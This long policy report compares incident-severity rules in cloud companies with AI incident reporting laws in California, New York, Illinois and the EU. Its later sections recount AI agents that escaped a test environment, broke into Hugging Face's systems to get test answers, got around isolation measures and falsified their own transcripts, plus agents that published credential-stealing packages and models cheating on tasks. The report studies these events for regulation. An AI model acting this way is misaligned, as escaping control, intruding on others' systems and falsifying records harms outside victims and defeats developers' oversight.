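The scales differ in what they measure. Atlassian's *Understanding incident severity levels* defines three levels, based mostly on how many customers lose a service and how important the lost function is, and leaves out how long the problem lasts. PagerDuty's *Severity Levels* has five levels and mixes several kinds of test. Level 1 includes severe impairment that lasts long enough to break the company's service agreement. Level 2 includes any event that an employee thinks needs a response. Level 3 includes a hazard that customers may not have noticed yet, in which a service has lost its backup and one more failure would cause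 an outage.

PagerDuty tells staff who are unsure between two levels to choose the higher one and review it later. This rule is sensible during an outage, but it inflates the count of severe incidents if nobody does the review. GitLab's support department has had a similar problem with customers' emergency requests. GitLab's *Document criteria for potential exceptions to our definition of emergency* calls the public definition clear but says that staff "rarely downgrade" requests that don't meet it.

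### The same hour on different scales

Suppose a service has a target of 99.9 percent availability over 30 days, and something goes wrong for exactly one hour. Whether the service meets its target depends on the kind of failure and on who is counting. The downtime in the table is calculated with weights that GitHub, another host of software projects, published in April 2026. GitHub counts all of a major outage as downtime, 30 percent of a partial outage and none of a period of "degraded performance". It calculates its own figures over 90 days, but the weights work the same way over 30.

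| What happens for one hour | Counted downtime | Share of error budget | Atlassian severity | GitLab review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service is down for everyone | 60 minutes | 139% | 1 | Required |
| The service is unavailable to some customers | 18 minutes | 42% | 2 | Required |
| The service is slow but usable | 0 minutes | 0% | 3 | On request |

In the second row, the service meets its monthly target, so a team that wrote postmortems only after missing the target would not write one, while GitLab would require a review of the same hour. In the third row, the service could be slow for an hour every day and its measured availability would still be 100 percent.

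Before April 2026, GitHub classified every incident as at least a partial outage. Under that classification, an hour of slow service would have counted as 18 minutes of downtime with the new weights, but it now counts as none. GitHub made the change because it had been telling users that a working service was partly out, which is a fair reason. But anyone who reconstructs GitHub's uptime from its status updates, as the programmer mrshu does, has to account for the change.

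The change could also have affected how often GitHub declares an incident. GitHub (2026) reported four incidents in March and ten in April. Staff may find it easier to declare a minor incident when it no longer lowers the uptime figure, or April may have had more failures. Monthly totals had varied between two and six over the winter, so two months of data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

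GitLab counts an outage only when the error rate stays above a set threshold for five minutes. An engineer at Google once released a change that took down a critical service for four minutes, then immediately undid it. GitLab's rule would not have counted this outage, but Google gave the engineer two bonuses and had him describe the incident at a company-wide meeting.

### What duration and severity reveal

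Thresholds for length and impact make sense if people learn more from longer and more severe incidents. The best-known challenge to this assumption comes from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public incident reports that the software company Verica started in 2021. It held 1,803 reports from 598 organizations at first, according to ITOps Times, and nearly 10,000 a year later.

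Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, compared duration with severity in about 7,000 incidents and found no correlation, except a tiny one at two companies. One company's incident lasted 116 hours because engineers were updating logs, and they weren't very worried about it.

Nash calls duration "grey data" because someone has to decide when an incident began and ended. In the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025, connections to one of the company's databases began to fail at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October, according to AWS. BTW Media lists several possible end points: the main event ended at 2:20 p.m. the next day, Amazon said that all services were back to normal at 3:01 p.m., and engineers were still restoring some systems early on 21 October. Depending on the end point, the outage lasted about 14 and a half hours, a little over 15 hours, or more than a day.

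Many companies track their mean time to resolve an incident, but a few very long incidents dominate it. If nine incidents last 30 minutes each and a tenth lasts 116 hours, the mean is about 12 hours. Cutting the nine short incidents to 20 minutes each is a large improvement, but it lowers the mean by only about 1 percent. Nash's team repeated a Google engineer's simulation that split real incidents into two groups and shortened those in one group. In about a third of the runs, the improved group still had the longer mean.

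This is strong evidence against using the mean to judge a team. The lack of correlation is harder to interpret, because severity affects how hard people work on the problem. GitLab calls for an immediate all-hands response at level 1, while an engineer can leave a level 3 or 4 incident over the weekend. A minor problem may last for days because someone labeled it minor, which would hide any tendency for serious problems to be harder to fix. Google's trigger for slow resolution could also pick out problems that nobody was in a hurry to solve.

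Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Uptime Archive*, found a similar pattern with newer data. In companies' own reports about web services, duration and severity were unrelated. The companies had rated most of their failures as low severity, so the ratings varied too little to show much correlation. When severity was measured by the number of user complaints, it had a mild correlation with duration (0.3).

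None of these figures measures learning. Finding out which incidents people learn the most from would require following postmortems of both minor and serious incidents to see which led to fixes that prevented later failures. Studies of incidents at large cloud providers usually can't do this because they exclude minor incidents. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) analyzed 156 incidents from April to June 2025 and left out the lower severities as "low signal". *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) selected high-severity incidents at Microsoft that had detailed descriptions of the root cause. Both choices suit a study of serious failures, but they rest on the assumption that people learn less from minor incidents.

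The first of these studies also shows that a severity label can depend on more than impact. It covers incidents at severity 2 and "2.5". An incident rated 2.5 had as much impact as a 2, but staff resolved it during business hours. A shift from 2 to 2.5 could therefore occur just because more incidents happened in the daytime.

The workbook version of Google's *Postmortem Culture* gives the clearest case for analyzing an incident that did little harm. Google was retiring a rack of machines that held temporary copies of data close to users. The automated process failed halfway, so staff ran it again. This time the list of machines to erase was empty, and the software treated an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it erased the disks of every such machine in the world. Google's main data centers took over the traffic, and very few users noticed the slight delay during the two days it took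 to reinstall the machines.

Engineers then spent several weeks adding checks to the software. A similar incident occurred three years later, and Google says the earlier work "dramatically reduced" its reach. Google might never have done that work if it had looked only at what users noticed. But this is one example, without figures, chosen by a company that recommends postmortems. Google also credits its postmortem culture with reducing outages overall, but again gives no comparison.

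### Fixed triggers or a choice of incidents

Practitioners disagree about whether to set fixed triggers or to choose incidents for what they can teach. Google recommends defining the criteria before an incident, so that everyone knows when a postmortem is necessary. PagerDuty advises companies to base severity on measurements, such as the percentage of users affected. Fixed triggers also make it harder for engineers to avoid writing postmortems. In a hypothetical example in Google's workbook, two engineers who would probably write nothing if given the choice hear about a huge failure and are relieved that someone else will have to write about it.

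The main objection to required postmortems is that they take time and can become a formality. GitLab's *Proposal*, an earlier plan, would have ended automatic reviews for level 2 incidents because of the "overhead" and let staff request reviews instead. GitLab's current rule includes a label for requesting reviews but also requires them at level 2, so the company either reversed the change or never fully adopted it. The rule also requires a panel of experienced colleagues to approve every review, which should improve quality but adds work. Google warns that overloaded teams write poor postmortems with incomplete follow-up actions, which make the incident far more likely to recur.

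Nash favors deeper analysis of incidents over metrics such as duration, and also wants companies to study what goes right, including near misses. Counting near misses alongside actual incidents would show how often a system came close to failing and recovered. Few companies publish reports of near misses, which made up less than 1 percent of the reports in the first VOID study.

Nash concedes that deciding what counts as a near miss may be as hard as measuring the time to resolve an incident. GitLab gives a near miss the severity it would have had if the incident had happened, then handles it like any other incident of that severity. Someone therefore has to estimate what would have happened, much as the FDA's malfunction rule requires a device company to estimate what a malfunction could do to the next patient. GitLab's engineers have less reason to assume a mild outcome, because a severe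 rating leads to a meeting with colleagues rather than a report to a regulator.

The number of events is another difficulty. *Handling a Regional Outage* (Gergely, 2023), an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, reports that Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, has about 40 fiber-optic cable cuts every day. Customers rarely notice them. In July 2023, however, a storm in the Netherlands cut cables between two data centers when the network there was already busier than Azure's target, and part of the region went down for about eight hours. If Azure treated every cut as a near miss, it would have to write about 14,600 postmortems a year. Azure could instead automatically record how much spare capacity remained after each cut, and engineers could examine the cases with the least.

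People often can't tell what an incident will teach until they have analyzed it, so those who choose incidents for their lessons may pick dramatic failures or ones whose cause they already understand. A company could guard against this by also reviewing a small random sample of its minor incidents. The sample would show whether minor incidents have less to teach, which neither side of the argument has established. Google's list and GitLab's rule both let people add incidents on request, but neither includes a random sample.

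The answer may also be different for physical products. Cloud engineers can watch a service continuously and often undo a change within minutes, so they get many minor failures to learn from. Most of the damage is lost time and money. CRN's *Amazon’s Outage Root Cause, $581M Loss Potential And ‘Apology’* reports a preliminary estimate of up to $581 million in insured losses from the October 2025 outage. Cloud failures can also be dangerous, since some emergency services depend on cloud services, but if a pump maker waited for enough failures to compare, those failures would injure people much more often.

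### What outsiders get to see

Companies usually don't publish their internal postmortems. Customers mostly rely on status pages, where a provider announces its current problems, and on sites such as Downdetector, where users report trouble. Talluri and colleagues compared official reports from GitHub and AWS with complaints on a similar site, Outage Report. Complaints coincided with four of GitHub's five major failures and two of AWS's four. Many of the minor failures that GitHub announced had no matching complaints.

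Part of the gap comes from what each side considers a failure. About two-thirds of the complaints about GitHub were that the website was down, while GitHub's minor reports included slow performance and trouble copying projects. Timing also contributes to the gap. GitHub noticed a major failure at 4:06 a.m. UTC on 13 July 2020, early morning in Europe and late evening in the United States, and nobody complained at first. By the time complaints grew, GitHub had already found the cause. Neither source directly measures the service, so the comparison shows that they disagree but not which one is right.

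Talluri and colleagues also report that companies rate most failures as low severity, while complaints suggest medium severity. This is weaker evidence because they scored complaints relative to the smallest and largest surges in their data, so a failure with a medium score may still have drawn very few complaints. Complaint sites also have their own thresholds. In *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (2021), a failure counts when complaints rise rapidly above their usual level, so a slow decline in service could go unrecorded.

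Companies that sell outage alerts say that status pages are late. IsDown's *April 2026* (2026) lists 45 outages that the company detected an average of 22 minutes before the official pages changed. One outage, detected 3.6 hours early, accounts for more than a fifth of the total lead time. The list is an advertisement for early detection and includes only outages that IsDown found first, so it can't show how late status pages usually are.

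Whether an incident gets a public postmortem depends even more on the company's definition. By October 2023, Google Cloud had published more than 100 incident reviews that year and Azure had published 15, by Gergely's count. AWS had published none, although an outage that June had affected 104 of its services. AWS promises a public summary when an issue has "broad and significant customer impact" and meets one of several technical conditions, such as affecting a "significant percentage" of a service's infrastructure. Gergely asked AWS what "broad and significant customer impact" meant and whether it would publish a postmortem. Five days later, AWS published one, its first in almost two years. The AWS page lists 18 summaries since April 2011.

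Differences in what companies publish carry over into any collection of their reports. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a set of 950 public incident reports for testing AI tools, contains 429 from Atlassian, 176 from Google Cloud, 120 from Azure and none from AWS. Atlassian's large share reflects how much it publishes and can't be used to judge whether its services fail more often than Amazon's.

Companies also choose what to put in the reports. After a fire at a Paris data center in 2023, Google's preliminary review said that staff had to shut down all of one "zone" and part of another. Customers pay for separate zones so that one accident won't affect both. Gergely concluded that the two had shared a building. Google's final review left this detail out, and the company did not answer when Gergely asked about it.

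People can dispute an incident's cause as well as its size. The Financial Times reported that AI caused an interruption to one of Amazon's cloud services in December 2025. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same problem could occur with any developer tool. Both accounts could be accurate if an AI tool interrupted the service after a person had given it too much access. If a record allowed only one cause, whether the event was counted as an AI incident would depend on who filled it in.

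## AI incident laws and the July 2026 model escapes

Cloud companies mostly write their own rules about which incidents to record and publish, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report some incidents to a public authority. In July 2026, OpenAI models left an internal test environment and broke into another company's systems. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect, and California said its law did not require a report.

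### California's four critical safety incidents

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone accesses, modifies or copies out the weights of a frontier model without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.)
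2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade its developer's or user's control, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. The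 second kind of critical safety incident therefore seems to require deaths, injuries or property damage on that scale.

Only the fourth kind covers a near miss. The first and third require at least one injury. If nobody was hurt, the first would not cover a foreign government copying a model's weights, and the third would not cover a model running for a month on servers its developer didn't control.

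The bill covered more incidents before its last round of amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes that the bill's supporters accepted to address opponents' concerns. One change limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The same round cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The exclusion for evaluations has a sensible purpose. Developers test whether their models will deceive them, and reporting every deception in those tests would fill the state's files with behavior the developers provoked on purpose. But SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control", so developers have to decide what those terms mean as well as whether either one occurred.

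A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The model doesn't have to be on sale, since the report must state whether the incident involved internal use. A model still in training might not count if it hasn't yet passed the threshold. Developers may report incidents with smaller models but don't have to.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and the note about internal use. A developer that learns more later can amend its report but does not have to.

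Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. The public can also submit reports, but the office is required to review only those from developers. SB 53 also requires another agency to recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", which determine who must report. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which determines what developers must report.

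### New York and Illinois

New York nearly adopted a much wider rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the amendment became law in March 2026 and aligned the act with California's law.

The original version of the RAISE Act required reports of "safety incidents". Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that these included signs that a model could do critical harm, such as acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The National Law Review notes that they also included the escape of model weights and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. These phrases describe the July 2026 events better than anything in SB 53. Reporting would not have required an injury, but a developer would still have had to judge whether the event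 suggested a danger of critical harm.

Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely tracking the other two states' definitions while adding mandatory audits by independent third parties. All three states define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The main differences in reporting concern time and the recipient:

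| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Ordinary reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |

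The starting dates for New York and Illinois come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois deadlines and recipients come from the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

General Motors put off its reporting deadline by putting off its own decision about the ignition switch. New York's law closes that gap by also starting the 72 hours when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. This makes reports faster and delay harder to excuse, but it doesn't make more events reportable.

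AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Because the laws use identical definitions, a developer can apply one test in all three states, but none of the laws covers an event that falls outside the shared definition. The FDA and the EU, by contrast, define a device incident differently, so one regulator may hear of an event that the other misses.

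### The EU's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires reports of "serious incidents". DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

- the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
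- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

All four are outcomes that have already happened. The EU's rule for medical devices also covers events that might have led to serious harm.

The causal test is loose by comparison. "Indirectly" would cover an AI system that misreads a scan if a doctor then relies on the result and gives the wrong treatment. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on applying the definition. Taylor Wessing (2025) summarizes the draft's test as a malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to one of the four outcomes. Providers commented on the draft until 7 November, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), and a final version could change the details.

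The word "irreversible" could exclude many serious disruptions. A six-hour citywide blackout is serious, but on an ordinary reading engineers reverse it when they restore power. A provider could argue that it must report a blackout only if the event destroyed equipment or records, or killed or seriously injured someone.

The draft guidance also narrows the third outcome. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that an infringement of rights is reportable only if it significantly interferes with protected rights on a large scale. Examples include a credit scoring system that excludes people whose names come from certain regions. This limit means authorities don't receive a report on every disputed loan, but someone has to notice the pattern. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, just as a hospital sees only a few of the cancers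 that a drifting detector misses.

Article 73 of the Act applies this definition to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. As adopted in 2024, it gives them 15 days to report most incidents, ten days to report a death and two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 73, a company whose medical device contains AI has to report only infringements of fundamental rights, since the device rules cover other harm. Providers that fail to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*.

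Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved many of the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date for one of these duties, assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so whatever its formal date, it can have little effect until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply.

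In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. The Commission wants its reporting to fit with the OECD's incident monitoring, Taylor Wessing says, but the EU's reporting duty has no equivalent of "AI hazard". The OECD's term can confuse safety engineers, who usually use "hazard" only for a dangerous condition. The OECD's definition includes events, so it covers most near misses.

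### A separate duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the reporting duty that matters for companies such as OpenAI. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to track and document serious incidents and to report them "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

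Article 55 relies on a definition of a serious incident that lawmakers wrote when the EU AI Act covered only AI systems with a particular purpose. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an October 2026 article by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, explains that lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared but left the definition unchanged. Under a literal reading, a model breaking into computers is a serious incident only if it causes a death, wrecks infrastructure such as a power station, infringes rights or damages property.

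The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines. It counts "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and gives cyberattacks and the copying out of a model's weights as examples. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, contains similar wording. Under the code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it knows its model was involved. Neither document binds the courts, but the Commission is the only enforcer and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

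### What happened in July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. As Arnold and Llerena recount, OpenAI had been testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the safety filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test, apparently without anyone telling them to.

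According to LawAI, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved took part in the attack. The agents also got around measures meant to isolate them from one another, and some falsified transcripts of their own activity.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Two earlier OpenAI incidents became widely known only later. In May, OpenAI agents flooded the public software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached.

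The Hugging Face episode could count as one incident or many, since it involved two models, hundreds of agents and one victim. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a developer should file one report or several. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* criticizes the Commission's draft guidance for a related weakness, its focus on failures of one agent on one occasion. As with the FDA's practice of taking one report for each suspect device, the choice of what counts as one incident could change the totals a great deal.

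### Why California's rule did not apply

The four kinds of critical safety incident give different reasons for leaving the event out:

| SB 53 category | Conditions the event seems to meet | Condition it fails or may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of weights | None known | No known theft of a frontier model's weights, and no injury |
| Catastrophic risk materializes | A cyberattack without human oversight; evasion of the developer's control | Harm far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
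| Loss of control | The models left the environment meant to hold them | No death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Controls subverted, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" |

In the second row, the models did two of the three things that SB 53 lists as routes to catastrophe, but the law requires a report only if the result was also catastrophic. Under an equivalent rule for devices, a pump manufacturer would have to report a frozen pump only if it killed 50 people. The comparison is a little unfair, because SB 53 was meant for rare disasters and the actual device rule for everyday ones.

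Arnold and Llerena divide the fourth category into three conditions and conclude that the event arguably fails at least one of them. They wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and one could still say that the models had simply used every means they had to solve the task. The falsified transcripts make it much easier to argue that the agents behaved deceptively, and that they aimed some of the deception at OpenAI, not only at Hugging Face.

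Whether the exclusion for evaluations applies depends on how broadly "this behavior" is read. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit attacks on computer systems, but not to elicit escaping from the test and deceiving the developer. Reading the phrase to mean the escape and deception fits the wording better, since the clause concerns deception against the developer, and Arnold and Llerena also lean toward that reading.

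The remaining requirement is that the event demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. One could argue that it does, because the models broke into a real company without help and the next target might be a hospital or a bank. Arnold and Llerena doubt that this is enough. They argue that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions, and that a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

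Both readings are reasonable, partly because SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring the increase in risk. If a company already believed that its model could carry out serious cyberattacks, it could say that the break-in confirmed a known risk and didn't increase it. On that reading, the more dangerous a company thinks its model is, the less likely it is to have to report an escape. The wording allows this, though the legislature presumably didn't intend it.

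Requiring every condition to hold also makes the category narrower than it looks. Suppose a company's lawyers think that each of Arnold and Llerena's three conditions has a 70 percent chance of being met, and that the conditions are independent. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that all three are met is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

The lawyers could therefore believe that each condition probably holds and still advise the company, correctly, that it probably doesn't have to report.

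The computing threshold may be a further obstacle. LawAI notes that public data do not show whether the unreleased model, which was mainly responsible for the breach, used more than 10^26 operations in training. If it did not, it was not a frontier model under SB 53, and the law would have required no report about it even if someone had died. GPT-5.6 Sol might have qualified, but whether a report was required would then depend on its part in the breach. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so this gap in the law is likely to grow.

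Like the more skeptical lawyers, California concluded that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). No court has interpreted the clause, and the state might have decided differently if officials had known everything that came out later. Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the rule is that a state collects incident reports partly to find out whether an event was deceptive or dangerous, but under SB 53 the developer has to decide that before the state learns that anything happened.

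The narrower rule has some merit because models often misbehave in tests. Arnold and Llerena cite the evaluation group METR, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. A rule that covered every such attempt could produce thousands of reports about models taking shortcuts in programming exercises. But an SB 53 report takes only a few lines, so developers could file many more before the burden became serious. The state would also need people to read the reports, which is usually harder to arrange than the filing.

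### The same event under EU law

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. LawAI's article doubts that the Act clearly required it to. Of the four outcomes, only serious harm to property plausibly fits, and for AI systems "property" seems to mean physical objects. Nothing physical broke. (SB 53 expressly includes intangible property, but its billion-dollar threshold makes this no help here.)

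The argument for a duty to report rests on the Commission's guidelines, which mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies out its own weights. Bastians and Herbosch infer from this that a model can be the attacker in a reportable breach. The inference is rather weak, because a model that copies its own weights is also what has been compromised, so the example doesn't show that an attack on another company counts. The code of practice gives better support. It calls for a report if the involvement of a developer's model "led to" a serious cybersecurity breach, and it doesn't specify whose systems must be breached.

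The other difficulty is scope, because the Act mainly covers models that a company has placed on the EU market. OpenAI says it never meant to release the internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch argue that this model's involvement was enough to bring the event under the Act, and that a report would then have to cover the internal model too. If OpenAI had been testing only the internal model, the same break-in might not have been reportable, even though the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same.

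OpenAI's report doesn't settle whether the law required one, since a company may report because it thinks it must or because it wants to avoid a dispute. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported the Australian one. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. This uncertainty is a weakness in the reporting definition, because a company that wanted to report as little as possible would have a respectable legal argument for doing so.

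### How governments responded

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded with an executive order in September 2026. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier. According to LawAI, the order also directed a state agency to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover losses of control like the Hugging Face breach.

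The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting alongside much larger changes. The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order a developer to shut a model down in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. These are proposals, so SB 53's definition has not changed. OpenAI had asked the state in August to extend the law to models still in training. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

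Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. It sued the company on 16 November. The suit accuses OpenAI of making AI agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect users adequately, according to Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The complaint as reported concerns how OpenAI built and supervised its agents, and a company can be liable for that whether or not it had to file a report.

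The state could still act under the narrow definition, but it had to rely on the companies' own announcements to learn that there was something to investigate, and then on a subpoena to get the details. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still didn't know in July, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. Even if OpenAI had filed SB 53's short form on time, it would have covered few of these points.

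The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk's summary of press reports, it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for more than a year, yet the Commission still had to ask how many incidents there had been. Some may have gone unreported because they didn't meet the Act's definition, and others even though they did.

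### Disclosure without a duty

Companies sometimes disclose more than the law requires. OpenAI told the public about the breach although California's SB 53 did not require it to, and Anthropic and Meta followed. Voluntary accounts can also be fuller than mandatory ones. OpenAI's announcements gave outside researchers enough to start asking useful questions, while a report under SB 53 would have gone to a state office and stayed confidential.

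But the Hugging Face breach was unusually hard to keep quiet. Hugging Face had detected and announced it five days before OpenAI came forward, and many people were presumably trying to find out whose agents were responsible. The RubyGems incident shows that OpenAI did not report everything to regulators, and an escape that harmed no outsider would have no victim to announce it. A regulator would want to know the capture rate, which is the share of all escapes that companies disclose, and one disclosure of a breach this hard to hide is weak evidence of that rate.

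The later disclosures are also hard to interpret as a trend. After July, AI companies had a strong reason to search their old records for escapes, and could admit to one knowing that many others had too. By November, the governor's office was speaking of "dozens" of recent incidents. Models had become more capable, so escapes may well have become more frequent, but the number reported would probably have risen even if they hadn't.

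Whether companies keep disclosing depends partly on what happens to those that do. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company that volunteers information will face more scrutiny than one that stays silent. OpenAI has since been subpoenaed and sued. These actions may be justified, and the company would probably have been investigated anyway once someone traced the agents to it. Still, a developer whose model has escaped without anyone outside noticing may conclude that silence is safer. LawAI's article suggests protecting those who report, as aviation does, though regulators would lose some of their power to punish.

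Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the current definition, the first summary could list no incidents, even though models from several companies escaped their tests during the year it covers.

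## AI developers' own records: what counts as model misbehavior

If California's first summary lists no incidents, the public will know about the 2026 escapes mostly from what the developers chose to publish. Developers also have a much wider range of misbehavior to record than escapes, since a model can lie to a user or fake a test result without leaving the company's servers. Device makers start from the word "malfunction", which is hard to apply to language models because no developer has written a specification that covers everything people might ask a model to do.

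A model's output also varies from one run to the next. If a model does something harmful in 8 percent of its attempts at a task, an engineer who repeats the task ten times has a 43 percent chance (0.92^10) of never seeing the problem. The engineer might then close the case as "no problem found", as hospital engineers do when a pump works again after a restart.

Context matters more in judging a model's behavior than in judging a pump's. Code that steals passwords may be the right answer in a security exercise on a practice network, but running it against a stranger's computer is an attack. The code can be identical in both cases, so nobody can classify the behavior without knowing what the user had authorized and what the model was connected to.

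### Specifications, policies and lists of behaviors

AI developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, rather than full specifications. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out, among other things, whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict. Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models leaves most decisions to the model's judgment and contains only a few absolute prohibitions. A departure from either document is an anomaly in the broad sense, but people can disagree about whether one has occurred.

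In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had three AI models judge whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec. The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each flag 100 of 1,000 answers as violations. They would agree on 82 percent of the answers by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so a kappa of 0.42 means they agree on about 90 percent. Even so, only about 48 answers would be on both lists. The judges would report the same violation rate while disagreeing about more than half of the answers that either of them flagged.

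Usage policies tell customers what they may do with a model. If a customer uses a model to write a fraudulent email, the customer has broken the policy and the developer will probably record misuse. Whether the developer also records model misbehavior depends on whether it thinks the model should have refused.

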